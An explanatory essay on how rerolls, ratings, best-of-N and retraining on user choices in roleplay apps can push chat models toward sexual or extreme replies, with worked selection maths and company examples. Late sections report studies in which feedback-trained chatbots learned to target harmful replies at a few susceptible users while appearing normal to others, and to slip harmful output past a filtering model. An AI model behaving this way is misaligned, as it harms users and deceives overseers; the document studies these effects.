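# How rerolling and rating select roleplay outputs toward sexual and extreme content

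## Rerolls, ratings and what companies do with them

In a roleplay app, users chat with a character played by a language model. The user picks a character someone else made or writes a new one (a short description, perhaps an opening scene), and the two take turns. Companion apps work the same way but centre on one lasting character, usually a friend or partner. Character.AI and its smaller rival Chai are roleplay apps, and Replika is a companion app. Character.AI opened its public beta in 2022, according to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*. AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the model narrates. AI Studio is Meta's tool for making characters that people can talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

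A language model picks each word partly by chance, so the same message can get a different reply each time. Roleplay apps let users who dislike a reply press a button to get another. This is a reroll, whether the app labels the button "retry", "regenerate" or "swipe". Many apps also let users rate a reply with stars or a thumbs-up, and some let them rewrite it.

### From the screen to the log

Suppose a user is playing a stowaway, and the captain who finds her politely explains the ship's rules. She rerolls. In the second reply the captain pulls a knife, and she replies to that version.

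In a blog post on its training methods, Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app, says it logs four signals about a reply: whether the user rerolled it, whether the user edited it, how many stars it got, and whether the conversation ended there. Each row of the resulting data set holds the model's input, its reply and the signal. On Chai, the polite speech would therefore be recorded as a reply that a user rerolled, and the reply with the knife as one that a user kept.

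Rerolls make up most of this data. At the time of the post, which dates from Chai's first reward models, the app served over 70 million replies a day. Users rerolled about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%, which comes to about 14 million rerolls and 700,000 ratings a day. A company that learns its users' tastes from ratings has to rely on the few people who give them, but it can collect data from every reroll, even when the user doesn't mean it as feedback.

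A reroll is a crude label because the log doesn't record the reason for it. Chai treats it as a sign of a bad reply, which is probably right on average. But the user playing the stowaway may have rerolled because the speech was dull, because the captain had already made the same speech twice, or because she was curious about what else might come up. She may have wanted violence, or any plot at all.

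### Two kinds of selection

Her choice immediately affects her own story. The model writes each reply based on the character description and the conversation so far. That conversation now includes the knife but not the polite speech, so the next reply will probably continue the knife fight. If she keeps choosing the bloodier of two replies, the story can get very bloody in an evening. Her choices don't train the model, so its weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine what it writes) stay the same. When she opens a new chat, the captain goes back to his polite speech, and other users' chats are unaffected.

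In pooled selection, by contrast, the company gathers many users' choices and uses them to change the replies everyone gets. The stowaway's reroll becomes one row among millions, and someone who has never rerolled, chatting with a village baker, gets replies shaped by those rows. The process can also reinforce itself, because users choose among the changed model's replies and those choices go into the next round of training.

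Here, the base model is the model before a given round of selection or training. The selection gradient is the direction and strength with which choices among replies shift a trait of later replies. For example, if users keep violent replies slightly more often than mild ones, the gradient on violence is small and positive. "Explicit content" means sexual text. Violent or otherwise extreme text is a separate trait with its own gradient, which may well point in the opposite direction.

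A user who complains that a chatbot "has become more sexual" could be describing either process, and the two look alike within one long conversation.

### How pooled choices change replies

Almost every method starts with a reward model, a second and usually much smaller model that predicts how a user or a paid annotator would judge a candidate reply in a conversation. William Beauchamp, Chai's founder, described the simplest version in a Latent Space podcast interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chat + AI with >1.4m DAU*. In that version, a model is trained on 50 million messages to distinguish the ones users answered from the ones they didn't.

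Where the data come as pairs, one reply preferred and one rejected, the standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

matches the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores mean a coin flip. A lead of one point means that A wins about 73% of the time. The scores have no meaning beyond this. A high score predicts that people will choose the reply, and whether the reply is good for them, or even good writing, doesn't enter into it.

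A company can use the reward model in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N, in which the company generates N replies to the user's message, scores them all, and shows only the highest-scoring one. Beauchamp said that Chai generates 16. Best-of-N doesn't change the chat model's weights, but it is still pooled selection, because the reward model reflects the preferences of the whole user base and determines which reply each person sees.

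Rejection sampling goes a step further and trains on the winners. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's paper on the models behind AI Studio, set out the steps. They take messages from real user traffic, generate several candidate replies to each, and score them with the reward model. If the best one clears a threshold, they add it to a training set, and the chat model then learns to imitate that set. (Chai uses "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N, which invites confusion. The difference is whether the winning reply merely goes to the user or also goes into training.)

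In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model, since a reward model is only reliable on replies that resemble the ones it learned from. PPO and GRPO, which appear in company documents, are varieties of this method. Another method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. A reroll supplies such a pair with almost no extra work, since the user keeps one reply and discards the other. *Building and Aligning LLM using User Data and RL*, a set of personal notes by binghe2727, describes using swipes for DPO in this way.

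### What the companies have said

Chai is the clearest case. In the blog post, the company reports that it settled on a reward model trained to predict rerolls and ends of conversation together. According to the model timeline on its website, Chai used PPO in May 2023 to make the chat model itself less likely to write replies that end a session. In June it introduced a larger reward model, trained on 100 million signals to reduce the reroll rate and lengthen chats. By March 2024 it was running DPO on "user preference datasets", though it doesn't say what they contain. In the entry for November 2025, Chai gives the goal of its newer training research as more revenue and more screen time.

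Meta also trains on user behaviour. Nie and colleagues mention that users regenerate replies, but they don't include this among the five signals they list as tried: whether the user carried on within ten minutes, a "love" reaction, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They used only carrying on and the thumbs-up to select training data. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies for how engaging they were, because Nie and colleagues found the behavioural signals noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta also removes traffic that fails its safety and privacy checks before annotation and training, which presumably excludes a good deal of explicit roleplay.

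Character.AI's practices are less clear. Its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, allows it to use data "to train our artificial intelligence/machine learning models". Terms.Law (2026), an automated assessment of the version in effect since 1 July 2026, includes chats in the data the company collects and lists no opt-out open to all users. BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, which summarises the company's own page on model training, reports an opt-out for accounts in the UK and the European Economic Area.

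The nearest thing to a statement from Character.AI about rerolls and ratings is second-hand. Blockchain News, summarising a company post about the Kaiju models, mentions "reinforcement learning based on user feedback". That feedback might mean stars, rerolls or something else. Kaiju's training may also differ from that of the models people talk to now, since AI Engineer reports that the company moved toward open-source models in 2025. It seems safe to say that Character.AI trains on chats, and it has likely trained on some form of user judgement, but it is a guess that it trains on rerolls in particular.

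The evidence for Replika is even thinner. RoboRhythms, a blog that compares companion apps, reports that outside model suppliers aren't allowed to train on Replika's chats, which leaves open what Replika itself does with them. AI Dungeon also has a retry button, but that alone doesn't show that Latitude, the company that runs the game, trains on retries.

Training on users' chats is also common outside roleplay. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six US chatbot developers, including Meta and OpenAI, and found that all six train on users' chats by default and that some don't let users opt out.

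### Legal limits on training with chats

China has gone furthest in regulating this for companion services. Five government bodies issued interim measures on human-like AI interaction in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July, as Duball reported for the privacy association IAPP. They apply to services that imitate a human personality and keep up an ongoing emotional interaction with the public in China. Under the last paragraph of Article 16, providers may not train models on interaction data that counts as the user's sensitive personal information, unless the user has given separate consent or another law provides otherwise. The full text is available in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

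CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* shows that the December 2025 draft required separate consent for users' interaction data in general, not only for sensitive information. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged this the most burdensome of the draft's operating requirements, and Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that such data would become almost impossible to obtain. The final text is much milder because it restricts only sensitive information. On a plain reading, a provider in China can still train on the fact that a user rerolled a captain's speech. Whether it can train on a reroll in a sexual scene depends on whether the scene counts as sensitive information about the user, and the measures don't define the term.

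Other articles may affect content more. Article 8 forbids providers from generating material that is pornographic or promotes violence, and from pandering to users to the point of emotional dependence. Article 11 requires training data to comply with the law and asks providers to make outputs safer through techniques such as adversarial training. An app that complied would have to suppress explicit replies even if users liked them. But the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

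Elsewhere, the new companion laws mostly address matters other than training. Duball describes the EU's AI Act and several US state laws as requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and says some states add user-safety duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does affect training, and ConductAtlas points out that its stricter Article 9 applies when chats reveal special categories of data.

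### Why replies might escalate

So at least one large app has trained on rerolls, a much larger company trains on related signals, and the law in most places allows it. If replies on such apps do drift toward the sexual or the extreme, there are three main candidates for the cause:

- A minority of users, the seekers, reroll in order to get more explicit or extreme replies, and because they reroll so much, their taste dominates the pooled data.
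- The filter, a classifier that blocks or replaces replies that break an app's content rules, distorts what users see and what they reroll, so that a change in the filter can pass for a change in the model.
- The feedback signal itself favours intensity, because a shocking or arousing reply keeps people typing whether or not they wanted it, and a reward model trained on that behaviour scores such replies higher.

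A fourth possibility is that most users simply prefer this content and training gives them what they like. Beauchamp comes close to saying so. In the Latent Space interview, he described a surprisingly strong link between what users enjoy and what isn't "family friendly". His example was swearing, and he claimed that he could make any model 20% funnier by training it to swear. He also argued that people's tastes are "pretty correlated", so optimising for everyone at once works very well. He gave no data for either claim, and liking swearing is quite different from liking sexual or violent scenes. But if he is right about the correlation, the typical user's preferences would push training in the same direction as the seekers' preferences, only less strongly.

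## How choosing among replies shifts what a model writes

All four explanations depend on how much more often users keep one kind of reply than another. The effect of this gap on the model is calculated the same way whether the gap comes from a few users seeking sexual or extreme content, a broad taste for it, a filter or the feedback signal. A small gap can have a small or very large effect, depending on what the company does with users' choices.

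### From keep rates to a changed model

Take one message from a user, and suppose the base model answers it with reply y with probability p(y). Let a(y) be the probability that a user who sees y keeps it instead of rerolling. If the company collects only the kept replies, y turns up among them with probability

q(y) = p(y) · a(y) / E[a]

where E[a] is the average keep rate, the sum of p(y) · a(y) over all possible replies. (The formula also describes one patient user who rerolls until something suits her. As long as her standards don't change along the way, the reply she stops at follows q.)

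Now score every reply for some trait e. For explicitness, let e be 1 if the reply is explicit and 0 if it is mild. The average of e was E[e] before users chose, and among the kept replies it is E[e · a] / E[a]. The difference is

shift in e = E[e · a] / E[a] − E[e] = Cov(e, a) / E[a]

The covariance is positive when replies with more of the trait are kept more often. The shift in the trait's average from all replies to kept replies is the selection gradient for one round. If the company then trains the model on the kept replies, and the model learns to reproduce them exactly, the model's average shifts by the same amount.

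Suppose the base model writes explicit replies 5% of the time, and users keep 90% of explicit replies and 80% of mild ones. (The 80% is in line with Chai's overall reroll rate of about 20%, but the 90% is invented.) Out of 1,000 replies, users keep 45 of the 50 explicit ones and 760 of the 950 mild ones. Explicit replies make up 45 of the 805 kept, or 5.6%, so one round of selection raises their share by 0.6 percentage points.

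For a yes-or-no trait like this, odds are easier to work with than shares:

new odds = old odds × (keep rate of explicit replies / keep rate of mild replies)

Here the ratio of the keep rates is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Users who reroll out of curiosity, whatever the reply was, don't change this ratio because they lower both keep rates in the same proportion. Since only the ratio matters, these rerolls distort the result only if they are more common after one kind of reply.

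Biologists use this covariance in the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *The Price equation program* (2018) gives the same form, including the case where each individual is either type 0 or type 1. Others have applied the equation outside genetics, for example to the selection of music loops, according to *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014).

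In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the equation for language models in reinforcement learning. The full version has a second term, called transmission, for changes in the trait between parent and offspring. That term is zero for any trait determined by the text alone, such as explicitness, because the same reply is equally explicit whichever version of the model writes it.

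Their paper also shows that a trait can spread even if nobody wants it. In a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each, the reward depended only on a hidden "quality", but the trait was more common among the good replies. Training made the trait more common, and made it less common in versions where the correlation was negative. Similarly, roleplay users might keep replies because they are long or lively. If the explicit replies also tend to be lively, explicitness rises too. A positive gradient on explicit content is therefore weak evidence that users want it.

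### Rerolling by hand and best-of-N

A user who wants explicit content can get it by rerolling, even if the model itself doesn't change. If each draw has a 5% chance of being explicit, the chance of getting at least one explicit reply in n draws is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for 10 draws and 64% for 20. With 10 draws, the chance falls to about 10% if the rate per draw is 1%, and rises to 89% if it is 20%.

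Best-of-N follows the same formula. If the reward model always scores explicit replies above mild ones, every user sees an explicit reply whenever at least one of the N candidates is explicit, just as a user seeking one would by rerolling. Explicit replies then make up 19% of those shown at N = 4 and 56% at N = 16. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes early experiments in which Chai used N = 4, and Beauchamp's later account says the company used N = 16.

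Worryingly, picking the top-scoring reply ignores how far its score is above the others. In one of their labelling schemes, Irvine and colleagues marked a reply 0 if the user rerolled it and 1 if not, so a reward model trained on those labels estimates a(y), the probability that a user keeps reply y. If users keep 90% of explicit replies and 80% of others, an accurate reward model would always rank an explicit reply above the others, provided nothing else affected the score. With the same users and tastes, training once on the kept replies raises the explicit share from 5% to 5.6%, whereas picking the top-scoring reply out of 16 raises it to 56%.

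Many other things also affect the score. Suppose being explicit adds one point to a reply's score, and everything else about the reply varies the score as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so that an explicit reply beats a mild one 73% of the time. Then explicit replies make up about 9% of those shown at N = 4 and 11.5% at N = 16, and their share can't pass 12.5% however many candidates the company generates. A real reward model probably falls between this case and the extreme one, but its exact position has to be measured.

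Best-of-N can multiply the share of replies with a given trait by at most N. A kind of reply that the base model writes once in 10,000 times can't appear more than about 16 times in 10,000 under best-of-16. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that best-of-N output beats the base model's in at most N/(N+1) of comparisons, which is 80% for four candidates and 94% for sixteen. They also proved that its KL divergence from the base model (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) is at most log(N) − (N−1)/N, which is 0.64 for four candidates and 1.84 for sixteen.

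*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports that this win rate is about as high as any method can reach for a given distance, so best-of-N moves the model little for what it gains. But one trait can still change a lot when the total distance is small. The jump from 5% to 56% explicit is well within the total distance of 1.84.

### How rounds compound

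Irvine and colleagues planned to run pooled selection as a "data fly-wheel", using the latest conversations to fine-tune the language model and the reward model in turn. If the ratio of keep rates stays the same, each round multiplies the odds by it again. Starting from 5%, the explicit share becomes:

| Keep rate of explicit ÷ keep rate of mild | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
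|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.125 | 5.6% | 8.7% | 14.6% |
| 1.5 | 7.3% | 28.6% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 62.7% | 98.2% |

Even at the weak ratio of 1.125, the share of explicit replies reaches 50% in 25 rounds and 95% in 50. The company might not notice from its usual figures, because the reroll rate improves modestly over the first 25 rounds, from 19.5% to 15%, while explicit replies become ten times as common.

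Training on the winners of best-of-N compounds much faster. If explicit replies always win, two rounds of training on the best of four have the same effect as choosing the best of 16 once, and 56% of replies become explicit. A third round raises this to 96%.

These figures assume that the ratio never changes and that the model learns the selected replies perfectly. Both assumptions are doubtful. Users may tire of explicit replies as they become common, which would shrink the ratio. Soubki and colleagues present the Price equation as a way to account for change between two versions of a model, not as a forecast. In one experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a small model during reinforcement learning on maths problems. The features that correlated with reward at the start mostly rose for three to five updates and then levelled off, even though the model's accuracy kept improving.

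Learning by small gradient steps also differs from exact reweighting. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyzes a mixture of components whose weights come from a softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. Under plain gradient ascent, each component's raw score changes in proportion to its current weight, so a rare component's score changes slowly. With just two kinds of reply, one having share w, the logarithm of the odds changes at a rate proportional to 2w(1 − w). This factor is 0.095 at a share of 5% and 0.5 at a share of 50%, so the drift is about five times slower at 5% than at 50%. The table is therefore a better guide to imitation of kept replies, as in Meta's rejection sampling, than to reinforcement learning.

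### What the theory of curated retraining proves

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied this loop in general in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating case was Midjourney, an image generator that shows four pictures for each prompt. The user enlarges a favourite, and the enlarged pictures go into a public data set from which later models may learn.

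In their version, the model produces K candidates and a user picks candidate x with probability e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K. This is the Bradley–Terry rule extended beyond pairs. The next model then learns the distribution of the picks. As K grows, the update approaches

p_next(x) = p(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

which is the keep-rate formula with e^r in place of a. A small K acts as a brake, because the update can never multiply the probability of an output by more than K.

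They proved that the average of e^r rises each round by at least (K−1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the maximum of e^r. The average rises fastest when people like some outputs much more than others, and it stops rising only when all outputs are equally liked. In the limit, the model produces only the outputs that had the highest reward to begin with. If those are explicit, all other replies disappear, including ones that users liked nearly as much.

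They also found that, for large K, t rounds of retraining on users' picks give the same model as one run of ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β = 1/t for drifting from the starting model. So a company that only keeps fine-tuning on users' picks, without ever running reinforcement learning, ends up with the same model as one that runs it with an ever weaker penalty.

The proofs rely on strong assumptions. They assume that everyone shares one reward function, which has an upper limit and never changes. They also assume that the model fits its training data exactly, that it trains only on curated outputs, and that the starting model already produces the best outputs some of the time.

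Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on toy data and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, but not on text. When they selected images by how strongly a classifier identified them as aeroplanes, the image model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When they selected for the classifier's confidence in any class, the class proportions still became more uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, which is another example of hitchhiking.

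Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, relax earlier assumptions by letting raters be noisy and differ in taste. The loop still converges on whatever scores highest on average. With an unlimited number of candidates, the gain per round is at least the variance of the averaged score divided by its mean. They also showed that a small change in the rewards can completely change which outputs the loop converges on, which seems relevant to an app where explicit and mild replies score almost equally. Their model treats the noise on each candidate as independent, though, which fits raters whose moods change better than people who consistently want the same thing.

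*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies selection by two lasting camps with different preferences. A fraction q of the picks are made according to one reward function and the rest according to a second. If each camp's favourites hold little appeal for the other, the model settles into a mixture instead of collapsing, and the first camp's favourites make up a share close to q.

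The condition about appeal does a lot of work. Suppose that seekers make 10% of the picks and always choose an explicit reply, with enough candidates that there always is one. If everyone else keeps explicit replies half as often as mild ones, the explicit share settles at 20%. If everyone else is indifferent, nothing pushes back, and the share goes from 5% to 67% in ten rounds and on towards 100%. The tipping point comes when the others keep explicit replies 90% as often as mild ones. A small group can therefore take over a model when the majority only mildly dislikes what the group wants. (The 10% is a share of picks and not of people.)

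In experiments by Falahati and colleagues, minorities fared worse than under the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the images stayed varied when two camps had equal weight, with an entropy (a measure of variety) of 1.10. When the smaller camp made 30% of the picks or fewer, entropy fell to about 0.1 or below, which means nearly all the images came from one class. They also retrained GPT-2, a small, old language model, for two camps that wanted replies of different lengths. The further apart the target lengths were, the wider the spread of lengths the model kept.

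In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) imagined a rival company that pays people to pick bad outputs. Their mathematics doesn't depend on motive, so it applies to any two groups with different tastes. If outputs that score high with one group also tend to score high with the other (a positive covariance again), the model still ends up maximising the first group's reward. If the covariance is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and the first group's average reward may rise and fall without reaching its maximum.

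Hardly any of this work concerns text. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), which studies several models trained in connected loops, cites a 2026 result on language by Wang and colleagues. They found that retraining a model on its own output, combined with feedback from deployment, can systematically amplify a bias in preferences. Nearly all of the theory also assumes that users' tastes stay fixed while the model changes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops that assumption, so it seems better suited to apps that people use every day for months.

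### When the drift stops or reverses

Selection can also make explicit replies rarer, because the formula does not favour them. If users reroll explicit replies more often than mild ones, the ratio falls below 1 and the explicit share shrinks every round. With a ratio of 0.5, five rounds take it from 5% to 0.2%. Best-of-N is just as strong in this direction. If the reward model always ranks explicit replies last, users see one only when all the candidates are explicit, which at N = 4 and a 5% base rate happens once in 160,000 messages. On an app whose users mostly want adventure stories, explicit replies could become rare without anyone at the company deciding that they should.

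The gradient is also zero when the base model never writes explicit replies, because users have none to keep. In the toy model of Soubki and colleagues, a trait that no reply displayed could not increase or decrease, however strongly it correlated with reward.

A real language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so rarity delays the drift without preventing it. With a ratio of 2, a reply type that starts at one in 10,000 reaches half of all replies in about 13 rounds. A company is unlikely to notice the drift in a small test before then, because there would be too few examples to count. A neural network trained on suggestive replies may also start to write explicit ones that no user ever picked, which could not happen under exact reweighting.

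Developers can also hold the model back with a penalty on the KL divergence from its starting point. The best model under such a penalty has

new odds = old odds × e^(lead / β)

where the lead is how many points the reward model gives explicit replies over mild ones. A stronger penalty (a larger β) makes the multiplier smaller, but it stays above 1 as long as the lead is positive. So the penalty limits the drift and doesn't reverse it. The limit also depends on keeping the same starting point. If each new round measures distance from the latest model instead of the original, the multipliers stack up just as they do in the table.

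Mixing in other data has a similar effect. With a keep-rate ratio of 2 and no mixing, the share of explicit replies would rise to nearly 100%. It would level off at 17% if half of each round's training data came from the original model, and at 81% if only a tenth did.

With K candidates, Zhao and colleagues could guarantee a stable end point only if the fixed data made up more than (K−1)/K of the total, or over three quarters for K = 4. It isn't known what happens below that threshold. Wei and Zhang showed that when two groups' tastes conflict, adding real data doesn't guarantee that the model still serves the first group.

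The most direct remedy is to subtract points for the trait itself. Soubki and colleagues suggest a reward of the form r − λs, where s measures the unwanted trait and λ is the size of the penalty. For a yes-or-no trait, the gradient reaches zero when λ equals the lead, and it turns negative when λ is larger. This needs a classifier that can measure the trait. One that recognises sex and misses torture would leave the gradient on violence as it was. (A filter changes the same sums in a less tidy way, by removing replies before users can keep them.)

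### Why ambiguous conversations matter most

The example so far has used one message and one base rate. In practice, both the model's replies and users' choices depend on the conversation. A user in the middle of a love scene may welcome a sexual reply that would put off a user buying bread from a village baker. The formula therefore applies separately to each kind of conversation, which has its own starting odds and ratio of keep rates.

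Suppose 2% of conversations are openly sexual. In those, the base model writes explicit replies 40% of the time, and users keep them twice as often as mild ones. In the other 98%, it writes explicit replies 1% of the time, and users keep them half as often as mild ones. If the model can tell the two kinds of conversation apart, five rounds of training raise the explicit share to 96% in the sexual conversations and lower it to 0.03% in the rest. The share across all conversations only goes from 1.8% to 1.9%, so an overall count would hide both changes. Most users would probably consider them an improvement.

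The trouble arises in scenes that could turn sexual or go another way. For example, a captain has locked the cabin door and is standing very close to a stowaway. Some users want the scene to turn sexual, and others want a knife fight or a confession about missing cargo. The text so far is the same for both groups, so the model has to give them the same mix of replies.

Suppose explicit replies start at 10% in such scenes, and each user keeps 90% of the replies of the kind they prefer and 45% of the other kind. If exactly half of the users want explicit replies, both kinds are kept at the same rate and the share stays at 10%. If 60% want them, explicit replies are kept at 1.14 times the rate of the others, and after ten rounds they make up 30% of the total for all users, including the 40% who prefer the other kind. If only 40% want them, the share falls to 3%. A modest change in the user base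 would alter very little in clear-cut conversations, but in ambiguous ones it determines whether explicit replies become more or less common.

If each reply to an ambiguous turn has a 10% chance of being explicit, a user who plays five such turns has a 41% chance of getting at least one explicit reply. At 30% per reply, the chance is 83%. If she keeps that reply, it becomes part of the conversation, which then resembles the openly sexual ones in which the model learned to escalate. The model then escalates here too, even though it wrote the first explicit line itself. Pooled selection makes that first line more likely, and selection within the conversation drives the escalation that follows.

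Some evidence suggests that training teaches models to follow cues like these too readily. In another experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a small language model answered arithmetic questions with four options, and each prompt included a suggestion supposedly made by "another person". Training rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every suggestion in a later test, where all of them were wrong. When they were right 25% of the time, no better than chance, or only 10%, it learned to ignore them.

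By analogy, if a compliment usually comes before a scene that users want to become sexual, a model may learn to treat any compliment as a cue to make the scene sexual. But arithmetic is very different from roleplay, and the model had only half a billion parameters, so the result is only a reason to look for the effect in roleplay.

A conversation is also more likely to be ambiguous when the reward model reads only a small part of it. The first reward model that Irvine and colleagues used took only the last three exchanges as input, and a later version took the last 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words. An hour-long murder mystery in which the detective had just taken a witness by the hand would have looked much like the start of a romance to the model.

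## What each explanation predicts

A keep rate is an average over many people and scenes, and the explanations differ on what produces it. Small models of these explanations give different predictions about who drives a rise in explicit replies and what would stop it. The models use illustrative keep rates and user shares, not measurements from any app, to show how each mechanism behaves.

### A minority that rerolls a lot

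Divide users into seekers and everyone else, and let w be the share of logged replies that seekers produce. Seekers keep every explicit reply and 40% of mild ones. Other users keep 70% of explicit replies and 90% of mild ones, so they tolerate explicit replies but like them less. The pooled keep rates are then:

explicit: w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0.7 = 0.7 + 0.3w

mild: w × 0.4 + (1 − w) × 0.9 = 0.9 − 0.5w

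By the keep-rate formula, explicit replies become more common only if the first figure is higher than the second, which happens when w exceeds 25%. When w is below 25%, they become rarer with every round of training, even though a fair part of the log comes from people who want them.

w is the share of replies that go to seekers, which can be much larger than their share of users. Suppose 10% of users are seekers. If everyone sent the same number of messages, w would be 10%, below the tipping point. But if each seeker sends five times as many messages as anyone else, and the company logs one reply per message, w is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%. The ratio of keep rates is then 1.12, and an explicit share of 5% grows to about 14% in ten rounds, even though nine out of ten users keep explicit replies less often than mild ones. With 10% seekers, the tipping point comes when each seeker sends three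 times as many messages as other users. With 1% seekers, it comes at 33 times.

Logging one reply per message understates the seekers' influence. They reroll 60% of mild replies, while other users reroll 10%. At a 5% explicit share, a seeker generates an average of 2.3 replies per message, and anyone else generates 1.1. If the company also logs the discarded replies, each reroll both expresses a seeker's taste and gives it more weight in the data, which raises w from 36% to 53%.

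The company can remove this effect by weighting every user equally, which means dividing the weight of each logged reply by the number of replies its user has in the log. With the same users, tastes and replies as before, w is then 10%, the ratio of keep rates falls to 0.86, and the explicit share shrinks from 5% to 1.1% in ten rounds.

Equal weighting doesn't always work, though. If the other users keep 85% of explicit replies instead of 70%, the threshold drops from 25% to about 8%, so seekers who make up 10% of users can push the share up even with equal weights, though only to 6% in ten rounds. Equal weighting also makes the data noisier, because someone who sent two messages counts as much as someone who sent thousands. A company may well think that its most active users deserve more influence.

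According to Nie and colleagues, Meta limits conversations with any one character to 3% of the curated data, however popular the character is. They list no similar cap for users. A cap on characters would partly substitute for one on users if seekers gathered around a few characters, but very little if they spread out over thousands.

The company's own sampling can change the weights too. Nie and colleagues wanted to train on prompts that were difficult for the model, so they first picked prompts with low average reward scores. Longer conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so roleplay and romantic prompts were over-represented by a factor of four. They then switched to prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score. An outsider who saw only the extra romance in the training data could easily have attributed it to users.

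The 25% threshold also assumes that the model can't tell seekers from other users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom rewarded harmful replies. Even when these were only 2% of users, the chatbots learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and behaved normally with almost everyone else. A roleplay model could likewise learn to escalate with seekers at any value of w. Equal weighting wouldn't prevent this, because it hardly changes what the data show about seekers' own conversations.

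The minority explanation has a pooled version, in which everyone gets more explicit replies once w passes the threshold, and a targeted version, in which only seekers do. Complaints from users who never wanted explicit replies fit the pooled version better, but they could also fit the targeted version if the model mistakes those users for seekers in ambiguous scenes.

### What a filter does to the log

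If the model writes an explicit reply 5% of the time and a filter blocks 80% of them, the user sees one in 1% of draws. The chance of getting at least one in 20 draws falls from 64% to 18%. The average wait rises from 20 draws to 100, so a user who keeps going until one appears rerolls about five times as much.

If the company then loosens the filter to block only half of explicit replies, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 draws immediately rises to 40%. Users would reasonably conclude that the company had changed the model.

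The effect on training is harder to predict because it depends on how the company logs a blocked reply. There are several ways to do it:

- The company leaves blocked replies out of the log. A model that imitates kept replies then sees only a fifth of the explicit ones, so it writes fewer of them unless users keep explicit replies more than five times as often as mild ones. A reward model trained on the same log learns something different, namely how often users keep the replies they actually see. If they keep 90% of the explicit replies that get through and 80% of mild ones, it still scores explicit replies higher. If the app uses best-of-N before filtering, it will then pick more explicit candidates, and users will run into the filter more often.
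- The company logs the blocked reply and treats the user's next press of the button as a reroll of it. The user may have wanted that reply and never saw it, but the log records a rejection. The recorded keep rate for explicit replies is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, and training pushes hard against them.
- The company attaches the reroll to whatever the app showed instead, such as a polite change of subject. Training then discourages polite changes of subject, which may make the model less willing to steer away from sex.

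A suggestive reply that just passes the filter may be the closest a seeker can get to explicit content, so the seeker keeps it. Without the filter, the same person might have rerolled it in search of something explicit. The filter therefore raises the keep rate of suggestive replies, and if the company pools the data, people who wanted neither suggestive nor explicit replies also get more suggestive ones.

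Filters usually miss some kinds of explicit text more than others, and training can also select for the kinds they miss. Suppose 4% of the model's replies are explicit in ways the filter always catches, and 1% in ways it always misses. Users keep the missed kind 1.125 times as often as mild replies, and the company trains on the replies that users saw and kept. After one round, the explicit share falls from 5% to 1.2%. It then climbs back to 3.3% after ten rounds and about 5% after 14, as the missed kind spreads. By then the filter catches almost nothing, although nobody set out to evade it. To prevent this, the company has to keep updating the filter to catch what it misses.

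Williams and colleagues saw something similar in simulations where a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. In two of the four settings, the chatbots still learned to write harmful replies consistently, even though they trained only on borderline cases that the second model had classified as harmless.

### Does engagement rise near the line?

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, made a much broader claim about borderline content in a November 2018 note on content rules, which the Dutch Ministry of Health later released in full among its emails. He wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line, people engaged more with content as it got close to that line, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He gave no figures, but said the pattern held for almost every category, including photos with revealing clothing or suggestive poses,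 and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

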